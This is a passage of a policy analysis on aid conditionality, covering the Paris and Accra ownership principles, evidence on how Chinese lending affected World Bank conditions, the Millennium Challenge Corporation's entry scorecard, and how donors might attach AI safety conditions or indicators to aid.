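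The Paris Declaration and the Accra Agenda for Action both allow donors to attach conditions to aid. In Paris, donors agreed to draw conditions "whenever possible" from the recipient's own development strategy. They may add others if they have a sound justification, do so openly, and consult other donors and the people affected. In Accra, they promised to agree on a limited set of conditions with each recipient and to publish every condition linked to a payment.

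A third meeting, in Busan, South Korea, ended in December 2011 with a statement that partnerships can succeed only if developing countries lead them. The statement, annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 March 2012 from the Permanent Representative* (2012), also says donors should not request performance indicators that conflict with a country's own strategy. The commitments are voluntary for developing countries that also give aid, such as China.

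Nobody can say exactly how well donors have kept the promise on conditions, because none of the Paris Declaration's twelve indicators of progress counts conditions or records where they came from. The record on related promises is poor. Governments acknowledged in Accra that donors often bypassed recipients' financial and purchasing systems even where these were good. The final survey in 2011 found that donors and recipients had met only one of thirteen global targets for 2010, the one on coordinating technical assistance. D+C, a German development magazine, reported that evaluators had found donors paying too little attention to ownership. An OECD review had warned before Accra that behaviour would change only if the incentives behind it did, as Svensson also argues. The World Bank did, however, cut the average number of conditions in its loans.

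Kenya's maize reform would probably have passed the Paris test. Freeing the grain market was official policy in the national development plan for 1979 to 1984, and Treasury officials had encouraged the Bank to support it. But the officials who wrote the plan did not control the cereals board, and the politicians who did control it did not want to give it up. So when a donor draws a condition from a published strategy, it knows that somebody in the government wants the reform, but not whether the people who must carry it out do.

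### Whose safety rules?

The ownership principle gives recipients a serious objection to AI safety conditions, because donors would write the rules while the burden of following them would fall on recipients. Suppose a donor gives a health ministry an AI system on condition that an independent office tests it first. If the ministry has only three people who understand machine learning, it may lose one of them to the new office, and patients will wait longer for the service. The donor's experts will also have decided what counts as a failed test.

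The complaint about authorship is largely accurate. In 2024, a UN advisory body reviewed seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them.

African governments' own plans, however, already include safety. In July 2024 the African Union adopted a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy that makes minimising risks one of its five areas of focus, alongside capabilities, investment and cooperation. Rwanda's 2023 national AI policy calls for ethical guidelines and trustworthy use of AI in government. Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 lists governance and ethics among the things its plans for infrastructure, data and research need to succeed. A donor could take a testing condition for public services from any of these documents and stay within the Paris rules.

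This answer to the objection has limits. Most of the harms that worry these governments are domestic, such as biased systems, lost privacy, and dependence on foreign models trained on foreign data. A donor that cares most about cyberattacks or biological weapons will find much less in their strategies to draw from. Many of the poorest countries have no strategy at all, as Guterres's figures showed. Where a strategy does exist, outsiders may have done much to shape it. Germany's aid agency, for example, helped Rwanda prepare its policy. O'Brien and Ryan describe an extreme version of the problem in the late 1980s, when IMF and World Bank staff drafted the papers that borrowers then presented as their own policy. A policy drafted with outside help can still be a country's own, but its text is a weaker sign of what the government will do.

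### Payment for restraint

Donors can reply that ownership concerns a country's own development, while dangerous AI can hurt people elsewhere, so paying a government to prevent that harm is compensation rather than tutelage. Whether this holds depends on who gains from the rule. Suppose a rule on AI costs a country 30 and benefits its own citizens by 10 and people abroad by 50. Adopting the rule without payment would leave the country 20 worse off, so it reasonably declines. Any payment between 20 and 50 would leave both sides better off. If its citizens gain 40 instead, the rule is worth adopting without payment, and a donor that insists on it is overruling the government's judgement about its own people.

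The ownership texts partly support this reply. Accra and Busan both call for development policy to be consistent with international commitments on matters such as human rights and environmental sustainability, but this covers only commitments that the countries have agreed to, and these do not include AI safety. The nearest thing to an agreement is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the United States, China and others in recognising that the most advanced models could do catastrophic harm. A year later, Kenya was the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes. These steps suggest that some recipients share the concern, but they create no duty that a donor could ask a country to honour.

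Governments have made compensation of this kind work before. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers poorer countries' agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes. The arrangement differs from a structural adjustment loan in that recipients had joined the treaty and shared control of the fund, rich countries had to give up the same chemicals on an earlier timetable, and payments depended on the cost of complying rather than on how much a government needed the cash.

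An AI condition would have to meet similar standards to count as compensation. The money would have to be added to existing aid, because threatening to withdraw a health grant unless a country regulates AI is a penalty. The donor would also have to follow the same rule at home, which most OECD countries do not yet do for risk assessments.

Few conditions on AI aid concern harm that crosses borders. A country getting its first data centre and a crop-advice chatbot poses little danger to anyone abroad. Testing the chatbot protects the country's own farmers, so the ownership objection fully applies. Cross-border harm is a stronger justification for conditions on a country that rents out large amounts of computing power, where checks on customers could stop a foreign criminal from using it, or on one whose companies publish capable open-weight models without adequate protections.

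Paying governments for restraint also gives them reason to exaggerate how hard it is. Collier noticed the same incentive among borrowers, who could raise the price of reform by overstating its difficulty. A government could threaten to loosen its AI rules to be paid for keeping them. A country with no means of building a dangerous model could sell a promise not to build one, and the donor would gain nothing. To avoid such payments, the donor would need an independent estimate of what the government would do without them. The Multilateral Fund could make this kind of estimate fairly easily for a refrigerator factory, but nobody has an equally good way of estimating how a ministry would have regulated AI.

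## Chinese lending as an alternative to conditional loans

The World Bank enforced its conditions poorly even when China lent little, but a rival lender can weaken conditions further by giving borrowers another source of loans. By 2020, according to the Center for Global Development, China's state-owned creditors had lent more than $800 billion to governments in over 150 countries. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how this lending affected the Bank's terms and its borrowers' conduct, but they disagree, partly because they measured different things.

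### How a rival offer changes the bargain

A country accepts a conditional loan if the loan's value to it, minus the burden of the commitments, exceeds the value of its best alternative. Suppose a World Bank loan is worth 100 to a government with no alternative. The Bank could in principle attach commitments with a burden of almost 100. If China then offers a loan worth 60, the limit drops to 40. If the Bank was asking for commitments with a burden of 50, it now has to ask for less, make its own loan more valuable, or lose the borrower.

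Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, recounts that when Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank planned to help pay for reconstruction. They wanted Angola to free its markets, become more transparent and stop pledging oil against short-term loans. China offered a $2 billion loan, secured on oil and repayable over 17 years. Angola took it and turned down the IMF and World Bank's adjustment programme.

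The Democratic Republic of the Congo chose Western debt relief over a larger Chinese loan. In 2008 it was negotiating with Chinese companies over infrastructure worth $9.2 billion, at least 90 per cent of its GDP, in return for mining rights. Signing that deal would have disqualified it from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors. The government cut the loan to $3 billion and dropped the mining collateral because the Western offer was worth more.

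A second lender can lead the first to attach either fewer or more conditions to its loans. Hernandez reasoned that the World Bank would set fewer conditions where Chinese money could replace its own, and more where new debts made a borrower less likely to repay.

### What "15 per cent fewer" means

Hernandez tested this on 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013, using the average number of conditions in the loans the Bank agreed with each country each year. That average rose from 6.5 in 1980 to 36.5 in 1988 and was down to 7.6 by 2013. The Chinese aid figures begin only in 2000 and come from AidData, a research lab that compiled them mainly from media reports. The model relates the number of conditions to the previous year's Chinese aid, comparing each country with itself over time and allowing for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

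In the abstract of the published version, Hernandez (2017) reports 15 per cent fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. This does not make literal sense, because the aid variable is a sum of money and has no percentage points. If the phrase means a one per cent increase, 5 per cent more Chinese aid would remove more than half of a country's conditions, which is implausible.

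The results section of the 2015 version gives a more sensible interpretation. The model uses the logarithm of Chinese aid, and an increase of one log point, which multiplies the aid by about 2.7, is associated with 16 per cent fewer conditions. On this reading, a country whose Chinese aid rose from $10 million to $27 million could expect about 17 conditions on its next loan instead of 20.

Even that estimate is probably much too large. Hernandez's tables report marginal effects, which in this kind of model are normally changes in the number of conditions. Hernandez converts the figure for China, about −0.15, into a percentage with a formula meant for the model's raw coefficients. The same formula gives absurd results elsewhere, such as 219 per cent more conditions for a one per cent rise in French aid. It would also mean that each extra policy area a loan covers, with a figure of 1.3, more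 than triples the number of conditions, whereas 1.3 additional conditions per area is believable. If −0.15 is also a number of conditions, nearly tripling Chinese aid removes about a seventh of one condition.

The result is also fragile. It loses statistical significance when Hernandez keeps only the control variables that matter, and regains it when the model also includes aid from the Gulf donors. It appears in low-income countries but not in middle-income ones, although Hernandez had expected middle-income borrowers to bargain harder.

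### Beyond Africa

Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, tried to replicate the study with newer data but could not do so exactly. Maroof also separated prior actions, which a government must take before the Bank approves a loan, from benchmarks, which mark progress but do not stop the money if missed. Hernandez had added the two together. Borrowers have little reason to bargain over benchmarks, and Maroof found no clear effect of Chinese aid on them.

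In Africa between 2001 and 2014, each additional log point of Chinese aid was associated with 0.06 fewer prior actions. The gap between no Chinese aid and $10 million is about 16 log points, which corresponds to roughly one fewer prior action, compared with an average of 13 per loan in Maroof's wider sample. The African estimate rests on only 121 observations, and it holds for aid on soft terms but not for China's more commercial loans. Maroof found no significant effect across 132 countries worldwide.

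Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan, two political scientists, got a similar result in 2020. Their study of American influence over the Bank covered its policy loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018 and included Chinese aid as one of several other factors that might matter. Chinese aid had no significant effect on the number of conditions. The estimate is precise enough to be informative, since a difference of one standard deviation in Chinese aid, which is far more than one log point, was associated with between 5 per cent fewer and 1 per cent more conditions. A country's relations with Washington mattered more. The countries that voted least like the United States at the UN got about 30 per cent more conditions than those that voted most like it.

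These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chinese aid may have removed about one condition from a typical loan to an African country in the 2000s, and it had no measurable effect on the average loan elsewhere.

### Competing on the project

The Bank can also respond to a rival by raising V, the value of its own loan, without changing its conditions. Zeitz (2020), in *Emulate or differentiate?*, tested this with data on Chinese and World Bank finance in more than 100 countries. In countries that received more Chinese finance, the Bank put a larger share of its projects into infrastructure-heavy sectors, rather than specialising in areas China neglected, such as schools and public administration. Zeitz found the same pattern across regions within countries. Some of this may reflect shared demand, since a government that needs roads will ask every lender for them, but the regional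 pattern makes competition a reasonable explanation.

Competition also changed the Chinese side. Devpolicy's *A new look at aid's great game* (2025), a review of a book by Skidmore, describes how China wanted Western members for its Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank to strengthen the bank's credit, and had to accept a design close to the World Bank's to get them. The review adds that the older banks had meanwhile weakened their own conditions to compete.

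### Who can credibly turn to China

An average across all borrowers can hide a strong effect on a few, because a government gains leverage from the Chinese alternative only if the Bank's staff believe it could get the money. McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* measures how credible the alternative is by how closely a country's votes in the UN General Assembly match China's and by how many Chinese aid projects it receives. Pakistan had 280 Chinese projects by 2017 and voted much as China did. Argentina got its first Chinese projects in 2007, had 67 by 2017, and was politically distant from China for much of the period.

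The votes matter because China rewards them. AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot* cites an estimate that a government whose UN voting becomes 10 per cent more aligned with China's can expect 276 per cent more aid and credit from Beijing. A government that votes against China therefore has a poor alternative to conditional loans, even if China is lending heavily to its neighbours.

McLean studied 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017, focusing on conditions that authoritarian governments would find threatening. These concern the rule of law, public administration and the management of public money, and often require a government to publish budgets or submit to outside scrutiny. Borrowers closer to China accepted fewer of them. Projects in countries whose voting records were one standard deviation further from China's had 1.1 more conditions on public administration, compared with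 an average of 2.1 among projects with any such conditions. Ties to China made no difference to conditions on other subjects.

The effect is large but limited to a narrow set of conditions, which helps explain why studies of the total found so little. The causal claim is less secure. McLean's model removes fixed differences between countries, but a government that becomes more authoritarian may start voting with China and resisting transparency at the same time. It might have refused the conditions even without Chinese money.

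### Why fewer conditions need not mean less compliance

A shorter list of conditions does not necessarily mean that borrowers reform less, although some commentators treat it as a sign that they do. All these studies give every condition the same weight, so a promise to publish a report counts as much as the sale of the national electricity company. The number of Bank conditions had also been falling for other reasons, and Moll and Smets found that actions beyond the first made no difference to a country's policies.

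A rival lender has two opposing effects on compliance. It reduces the borrower's loss from being cut off, which is only 40 in the earlier example of a package worth 100 and a rival offer worth 60, but it may also lead the Bank to ask for less. Without the rival, a borrower would keep a commitment costing 50 if the chance of being caught and punished was above 0.5. With the rival, if the Bank reduces the commitment to 30, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the borrower is more likely to cheat. If the Bank reduces it to 15, the threshold falls to 0.375 and the borrower is more likely to comply than it was without the rival, though with a smaller commitment.

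Prior actions also make the evidence harder to interpret. The Bank's staff seldom waive them, so governments carried out nearly every prior action in the data. Failures would instead appear as loans that never went ahead or reforms that governments quietly undid later.

*Undermining Conditionality?* (Watkins 2022) directly examines borrowers' compliance with World Bank project agreements and concludes that Chinese assistance reduces it. These agreements typically contain practical duties, such as keeping audited accounts or contributing the government's share of the cost. If Watkins and Hernandez are both right, borrowers with Chinese money make fewer promises and also keep a smaller share of them. Watkins's finding is more worrying for AI donors, because duties like guarding equipment and reporting on its use are much more like the terms of a project agreement than like a tariff reform.

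In a 2017 study of a longer period, the political scientist Xiaojun Li found that the link between Western aid and democracy in Africa, which Dunning had seen only after the Cold War, weakened again after 2000, as China became a large donor. The outside-option argument predicts this pattern, but the timing alone proves little. Western governments also began to value some African states as partners against terrorism after 2001, and many countries received debt relief in the same decade. Either change could have made threats to cut aid less effective.

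### The conditions in Chinese contracts

Chinese lenders seldom ask governments to reform, but they make other demands in their contracts. In *How China Lends* (2021), the law professor Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 contracts that Chinese state-owned lenders had signed with governments in 24 developing countries since 2000, and compared them with contracts from other lenders.

Every post-2014 Chinese loan contract in the sample contained or referred to a broad confidentiality clause. Some barred the borrower from revealing even that the loan existed. About 30 per cent of the contracts in the sample required the government to keep a special bank account as security, often funded by its export earnings, from which the lender could take what it was owed. Nearly three quarters had terms meant to keep the debt out of joint renegotiations with other creditors.

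More than 90 per cent of the Chinese loan contracts in the sample let the lender cancel the loan and demand immediate repayment after a significant change in law or policy. Many also had cross-default clauses, under which a breach of one agreement counts as a breach of another. Commercial banks use these clauses too, but some Chinese versions go much further. About half of the China Development Bank's contracts in the sample could treat actions against the interests of a Chinese entity as a default, and all of the bank's contracts treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as one. China's claim to lend without political conditions therefore holds for the borrower's domestic reforms but not for its foreign policy.

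*How China Collateralizes*, a 2025 follow-up by Gelpern and others, identified more than $400 billion of secured Chinese lending in 57 countries. Lenders mostly preferred cash in bank accounts, often in China, to assets like ports and mines that they would have to seize. This solves the enforcement problem that the World Bank could not, because a lender that already holds the borrower's money does not have to persuade its own officials to punish the borrower.

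These clauses lower the value of the Chinese loan as an outside option. A borrower that values the loan at 60 but overlooks the cost of tying up its oil revenue is overvaluing it. The clauses can also interfere with other lenders' conditions, since a government that has promised to keep a loan secret cannot fully meet a World Bank condition to publish its debts. Other creditors may start to demand priority too, an escalation that Vessereau (2025), in *Toward equitable debt contracts*, wants to prevent.

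The clauses in Chinese loans resemble the American conditions on chips more than the conditions in World Bank loans. They protect the lender's money, as the chip rules protect the seller's technology, and nearly all the benefit goes to the party that wrote them. Such conditions last because the lender has its own reason to enforce them.

### The fall in new loans

Most of the data in these studies come from years when Chinese lending was growing or near its peak. Lending to the poorest borrowers has since shrunk. Boston University researchers who track Chinese loans to African governments put the total at more than $28 billion in 2016 and about $2 billion in 2024, roughly half the 2023 figure.

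In *Competing with Belt and Road 2.0*, Parks (2024) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China was still the largest single source of international development finance. But by AidData's later count, more than three quarters of China's financing in 2023 went to upper-middle-income and high-income countries.

Bad debts explain much of the shift. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Tricky Balance for Development Banks and the Developing World*, 80 per cent of Chinese lending had gone to countries that were by then in debt distress. Beijing has responded by trying to reduce its risks. CKN's *Chinese Development Finance in a Shifting Global Order* (2025) describes Chinese finance as less patient than it was and closer to commercial lending. State-owned and private commercial lenders have also become involved, lending African governments $29.2 billion between 2000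 and 2024, a fifth of all Chinese sovereign lending to the continent, according to Boston University's *Brokers on the Ground*.

Many poor countries now pay China more than they receive from it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, estimated that the 75 poorest owed China $22 billion in repayments in 2025. A government in that position cannot easily threaten to borrow from Beijing instead of Washington. The retreat from Western lenders may also have been temporary. *The Political Economy of Chinese Debt and IMF Conditionality* (2021) notes that countries that borrowed from China eventually returned to the IMF.

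The estimates from Africa in the 2000s are therefore a poor guide to the Bank's bargaining position in 2026, because its position with its poorest borrowers has probably improved. But they show that an alternative lender can disappear within a few years. A recipient that accepts a worse deal on AI today because China is offering an alternative, or rejects a good one for the same reason, is assuming that the alternative will last.

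### Loans, chips and models

Money is the easiest kind of aid for a rival to match. A dollar from Beijing pays for the same cement as a dollar from Washington, so China only had to be willing to lend to become an alternative to the World Bank. Some parts of an AI aid package are much harder for a rival to match than others.

| What a donor offers | Who else can supply it | What the donor can still withdraw |
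|---|---|---|
| A loan | Any lender with money to spare | Instalments it has not yet paid |
| The most advanced chips | Very few companies, mostly American | Replacements and further licences |
| A proprietary model over the internet | Several companies in a few countries | Access, at any time |
| An open-weight model | Many companies, Chinese and Western | Nothing that the recipient has downloaded |

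Donors can ask for a lot in return for advanced chips because the alternatives are weak. If a country values a data centre full of Nvidia's best chips at 100 and the nearest Chinese substitute at 30, it will still accept commitments that it considers a burden of up to 70. This is why the Gulf states agreed to access controls and customer checks, and why a World Bank official negotiating a road loan could not have got equivalent commitments. Smuggling is an unreliable alternative for a government that wants tens of thousands of chips with technical support.

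Open-weight models are at the other extreme. Countries can download Chinese or Western models for free, so none will accept a burdensome condition in exchange for a similar one. The donor also loses its leverage once the recipient has the file. In the compliance inequality, B falls to zero, and no amount of inspection will make up for that.

Chip scarcity gives a donor leverage only over countries that need the scarce chips. A health ministry that wants a small model adapted for its nurses can run it on older hardware or rent computing power from several clouds. It is in much the same position as a government seeking a loan in 2010, when China was keen to lend. So countries that receive AI as aid in the strict sense will mostly want things a rival can also supply, while the strongest leverage is over rich buyers who receive no aid. Chip leverage may also weaken over the life of a contract.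 If Huawei's chips improve enough to raise the value of the Chinese substitute from 30 to 60, a country that accepted a commitment that cost 50 will no longer find it worthwhile when it replaces the hardware.

A donor can get round some of this by bundling an open-weight model with a grant of computing time, local test data and several years of engineering support, and attaching the condition to the support. China could offer the same package, but it would have to supply skilled people over a long period, which is harder to do at scale than lending money. Zeitz's findings suggest that suppliers might then compete by building larger and more visible projects, such as data centres, which may not be what a ministry with three machine-learning specialists needs.

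The type of condition will matter at least as much as the type of technology. If McLean is right, governments that can credibly turn to China for loans use that option mainly to resist conditions that expose them to scrutiny. A government with close ties to Beijing would then accept a requirement to lock the server room, but a requirement to publish tests of its police facial recognition system would be among the first it tried to remove.

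## The Millennium Challenge Corporation's entry test

A donor that requires good conduct before it pays has less need to punish broken promises afterwards. The United States founded an aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), on this idea, partly because World Bank borrowers had often dropped reforms once they had the money. President George W. Bush proposed MCC in 2002 and Congress created it in 2004. It is a useful precedent for an entry test on AI because economists have studied whether governments reform in order to qualify for its grants.

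### How a country qualifies

Each year MCC starts by listing the countries poor enough to be candidates. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the ceiling is a national income of $8,105 per person, according to MCC's *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In 2004 the ceiling was $1,415. The 2027 list has 91 candidates. American law bars another 13 countries from receiving aid, including Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, which are barred because of military coups.

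MCC then gives each candidate a scorecard. MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 22 indicators in three categories: ruling justly, encouraging economic freedom and investing in people. Most of the data come from outside bodies such as the World Bank. MCC sorts countries into three income groups, and on most indicators a country has to score above the median of its group. A few have fixed pass marks, such as inflation of 15 per cent or less. To pass the scorecard as a whole, a country must:

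- pass at least 11 of the 22 indicators
- pass Personal Freedom, an expert rating with a minimum of 25 points out of 60
- pass either Control of Corruption or Government Accountability

When an indicator's passing mark is the group median, about half of each group fails no matter how well everyone does, and a country can go from passing to failing because its peers improved.

The Secretary of State chairs MCC's board, which makes the final choice, usually in December. The board also weighs the money available, opportunities for American businesses, supply chains and foreign policy. Most of the countries it has chosen for large grants had passed the scorecard, but many that passed were never chosen.

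A chosen country negotiates a compact, a grant it must spend within five years. Countries that narrowly fail may get a smaller "threshold" programme. Compacts usually contain ex post conditions too, because governments promise reforms in the sector the grant supports. Little public information exists on how well they keep these promises, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Dive into New Data on "the MCC Effect"* (2015).

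### Liberia's scores

Liberia finished its first compact in 2021 and wants a second. allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reported in November that Liberia had passed 12 indicators, one more than it needed, as well as the Personal Freedom and Control of Corruption tests. MCC expresses most scores as a percentile rank within the income group. Liberia's rank was 98 for freedom of information, 93 for access to international markets and 73 for government accountability, but 9 for employment opportunity, 25 for girls completing primary school and 36 for child health. A country can therefore pass the scorecard while ranking below most of its income group on girls' education and child health.

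Liberia passed 14 of 20 indicators in 2023. Its score has since dropped, but it may not be governed any worse, because MCC replaced several indicators and the medians moved.

Liberia's main grant could hardly start before 2028. According to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), MCC officials hoped to finish designing the compact by May 2027, win board approval in September and sign in December. The country's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026, allAfrica reported. The office is evidence that the government takes the test seriously, but not that it has changed any policy because of it.

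### Countries that lost their grants

Mali had about 20 years of good government before soldiers seized power in March 2012, after which MCC cancelled its aid, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2013). Mali's loss was limited because it had already spent most of its grant of about $461 million, and only six months remained of the five-year term that began in September 2007. MCC had little choice, because American law restricts aid to governments that come to power in a coup.

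Ghana is a better test of MCC's resolve. Under a compact for its electricity sector, Ghana handed the state-owned distribution network in the south to a private operator in March 2019. It cancelled the contract that October, saying the operator's financial guarantees were invalid. MCC disagreed and withdrew $190 million. The World Bank of the 1980s would probably have delayed the payment and then made it. But Ghana did not reinstate the contract, so even an enforced penalty did not save the reform.

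MCC has been gentler with countries whose scores merely slip. Under its policy, the chief executive "may" recommend suspension. In 2007 the chief executive said he had responded to slipping scores with letters, and that MCC was helping those countries draw up improvement plans.

### Do countries reform in order to qualify?

The incentive depends on how much a reform improves a country's chance of being chosen. Call this increase s. With V as the value of the grant and C as the cost of the reform, a government gains by reforming if

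s × V > C.

If a grant is worth 100 and a reform costs 30, the reform is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. It might do that for a country just below the pass mark. A country far below the mark would fail even after reforming, and one well above it already qualifies, so the reform would barely change the chance of selection for either.

Johnson and Zajonc (2006), in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, made the first systematic attempt to measure the effect. They used the income ceiling to identify potential recipients and compared them with other countries before and after MCC's creation. After allowing for general trends, they found that potential recipients improved 25 per cent more indicators once MCC existed, for example ten instead of eight. They found no matching increase in economic growth.

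Their data ended in 2004, MCC's first year of operation, and they did not regard the results as conclusive, according to USAID OIG (2018), the inspector general's office that audits MCC. The comparison also assumes that richer and poorer countries would have followed the same path without MCC. They found no clear improvement in control of corruption, then the only indicator that every country had to pass.

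Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2011), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, looked at corruption alone, over a longer period. Among 62 countries under the original income ceiling, they singled out the 14 in the second quartile for control of corruption in 2002. These countries were just below the median, so they had the strongest reason to reform. The study measured corruption with a World Bank index that runs from about −2.5 to +2.5, with higher scores meaning less corruption.

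Between 2000 and 2002, before MCC could have had any influence, the average score of the 14 countries fell by 0.12. Over the next two years it rose by 0.09, a swing of 0.21. The other 48 countries swung by 0.06 in the opposite direction, so the estimated effect is 0.27. This is large on that scale, and it came before MCC had paid out any money.

The effect then faded. Using the same baseline, Öhler and colleagues estimated it at 0.20 for 2004 to 2006 and 0.14 for 2006 to 2008. They attribute the decline to the donor. Bush had promised $5 billion a year, but the 2010 budget was $1.1 billion, and the first compact did not take effect until July 2005. In the inequality, both s and V were smaller than governments had expected.

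The differences between countries also fit the inequality. Countries far below the median showed no reliable improvement. When Öhler and colleagues added the countries just above the median to the treatment group, the estimates fell by almost half, which suggests that governments that had already passed did little to stay above the median. Öhler and colleagues attribute this to MCC's weak threat of suspension and recommend making suspension automatic.

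These results are less solid than they look, because one country can change the estimate a lot in a group of 14. In a comparison of four-year periods, the estimate was 0.36, but it drops to 0.24 without the Solomon Islands, whose score rose by 1.07 between 2002 and 2006. An Australian-led force arrived there in 2003 to restore order after years of armed conflict, and it is a much more likely cause of the rise than the hope of an American grant. Similarly, the only sign of an effect among countries far below the median came from Georgia, where a revolution in 2003 brought in a government that had campaigned against corruption.

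The end of the earlier fall also accounts for more than half of the 0.21 swing. The 14 countries' average score was −0.75 in both 1998 and 2008. Because Öhler and colleagues grouped countries by their 2002 scores, they may have picked some that were having an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway. They tested for this by repeating the exercise with the 2000 scores and earlier years, and found no such recovery. That makes the explanation less likely, but with so few countries it remains possible.

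Bradley Parks and Zachary Rice took another approach in a 2013 report, surveying 640 officials and aid practitioners in 100 countries. Respondents rated MCC's criteria among the more influential tools donors use to encourage reform, especially on business registration, fiscal policy and corruption, but much less so on democratic rights. However, CGD pointed out that most of the sample already knew MCC and that only about 30 per cent of those approached replied. Respondents may also be wrong about whether the criteria encouraged a reform, or even about whether the reform happened.

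A broader survey in 2015, by Parks's team at AidData and the College of William and Mary, gave a very different result. It went to more than 40,000 people, of whom 9 or 10 per cent completed the main questions. It asked about 101 outside assessments of governments, and MCC's scorecards ranked 89th, though they came in the top three for land, infrastructure, and family and gender policy.

Both surveys could be right, since a finance minister who wants a grant may pay close attention to a scorecard that most officials have never heard of. The Center for Global Development also argues that the incentive effect is a bonus, because MCC needs some way to choose countries and the scorecards cost almost nothing. Donors of AI aid could argue the same, because an entry test may direct chips or money to governments that will use them well even if it changes nobody's conduct.

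### The agency since 2025

In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, moved to wind down most of MCC's work, but the agency survived. *MCC board approves projects, terminates others at much-anticipated meeting* (Saldinger, 2025) reports that the board approved some projects and voted on ending others that August, at its first meeting under the new administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* lists terminated programmes in Lesotho, Malawi, Togo, Timor-Leste, Tanzania, Mauritania, Kenya and the Gambia. Senegal, Nepal and several other countries kept theirs.

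These cancellations followed a change of policy in Washington, and MCC does not appear to have accused the eight governments of failing its test. Lesotho had been one of the agency's most dependent partners, with a first compact, signed in 2007, worth 23 per cent of its GDP, and it had qualified a second time. A government now considering a costly reform has to allow for the chance that a later administration will cancel the grant anyway, which lowers V. If fading promises weakened the incentive after 2004, the 2025 cancellations have probably weakened it further.

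The agency is also smaller. MCC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $609 million, about an eighth of the annual funding Bush promised, and proposes canceling $385 million of earlier funds that MCC has not yet committed.

Until 2025, MCC required countries to pass its Control of Corruption indicator, but now they can pass Government Accountability instead. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* notes that many experts had disliked the old rule because it gave so much weight to perception surveys. It also found that far more countries were passing in the top income group, which Congress had added only in December 2024.

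Governments may find it hard to tell what the test measures. MCC's rules of October 2025 describe the Personal Freedom and Government Accountability indicators as expert ratings, scored out of 60 and 40 points respectively. The Center for Global Development's article, published two months later, describes them as drawing on other sources, including a World Bank index and a measure of bribery risk. In Parks and Rice's survey, countries responded less to the incentive where people did not understand the rules well or suspected that politics decided the outcome.

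That suspicion is now better founded. The selection rules include a section on advancing "America First" priorities. On 17 December 2025 the board chose Ecuador for a compact, which had agreed in 2021 to exclude Chinese telecom suppliers in return for American refinancing. MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) credits Ecuador with a strong scorecard and a willingness to reform, and adds that a programme would show American commitment to partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. In June 2026 Zambia and MCC also agreed to move part of an existing $491 million farming grant to roads that serve a mineral export route, according to *Zambia and US Expand $491 Million Grant to Power Critical Minerals Future* (2026).

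Defaulting on its debts can also shut a country out. Ghana lost access in 2025 for this reason, but it is a candidate again and has begun talks on a third compact (Ncube, 2026, *Ghana Seeks a New US Grant Deal After Debt Default*).

### What an AI scorecard would need

MCC chooses indicators based on whether they are related to growth and poverty, how many countries they cover, whether the data are transparent and available, and how sound and objective they are. A donor could apply the same criteria to AI, replacing growth and poverty with harm from AI. Four indicators seem feasible, although a government could pass each one without making anyone safer.

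| Indicator | What an outsider could check | How a government could pass cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Whether operators must report serious AI failures, and whether a public body publishes the reports | Adopt the law and never enforce it |
| Testing body | Its legal mandate, budget and staff, and the tests it published in the past year | Test only harmless systems |
| Assessment of public systems | How many of a random sample of ministries' AI systems have a published risk assessment | Reuse one form for every system |
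| Chip-export enforcement | Inspections and prosecutions, and whether chips that exporters shipped to the country are still there | Prosecute small dealers and ignore large ones |

The donor should not score incident reporting by the number of incidents, because a country with many reports may have an honest system, and a country can easily lower its number by discouraging reports. The chip indicator concerns security and the other three concern safety, so averaging them would let a country make up for untested welfare algorithms with well-guarded data centres.

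MCC's median rule would work badly here. If 38 of the 46 countries in the poorest group had no testing body, the median score would be zero, and any of the other eight would pass, even if its testing body were a single official. Fixed minimum standards, such as a certain number of published tests a year, would be better.

Adding one AI indicator to MCC's existing 22 would also achieve little. Liberia passes 12 and could ignore a 23rd and still pass the test. An AI indicator would influence such a government only if it were a hurdle, like Personal Freedom, or if the donor used a separate scorecard for AI aid. Some donors might prefer to require ratification of a treaty, as the European Union does for certain trade preferences. Ratification is easier to verify than a score but is weaker evidence of what a government does.

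Several of the most important safety behaviours have no usable indicator. Outsiders cannot see whether a company protects its model's parameters well, whether it acts on worrying test results, or how it uses powerful models internally before release. No statistic records a government's decision not to use AI to track dissidents. Cloud companies know who rents their computing power, but they keep that information confidential. A scorecard would leave these things out, and governments competing for aid would put their effort into what it does include.

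Pressure can also corrupt the data. For years MCC took one of its indicators from the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries on how easy it was to run a company. The Bank discontinued the report in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. Investigators hired by the Bank concluded that senior staff had pressed for changes that improved China's ranking. An AI index would be even more vulnerable to this kind of pressure because, at first, there would be fewer independent sources to check it against.

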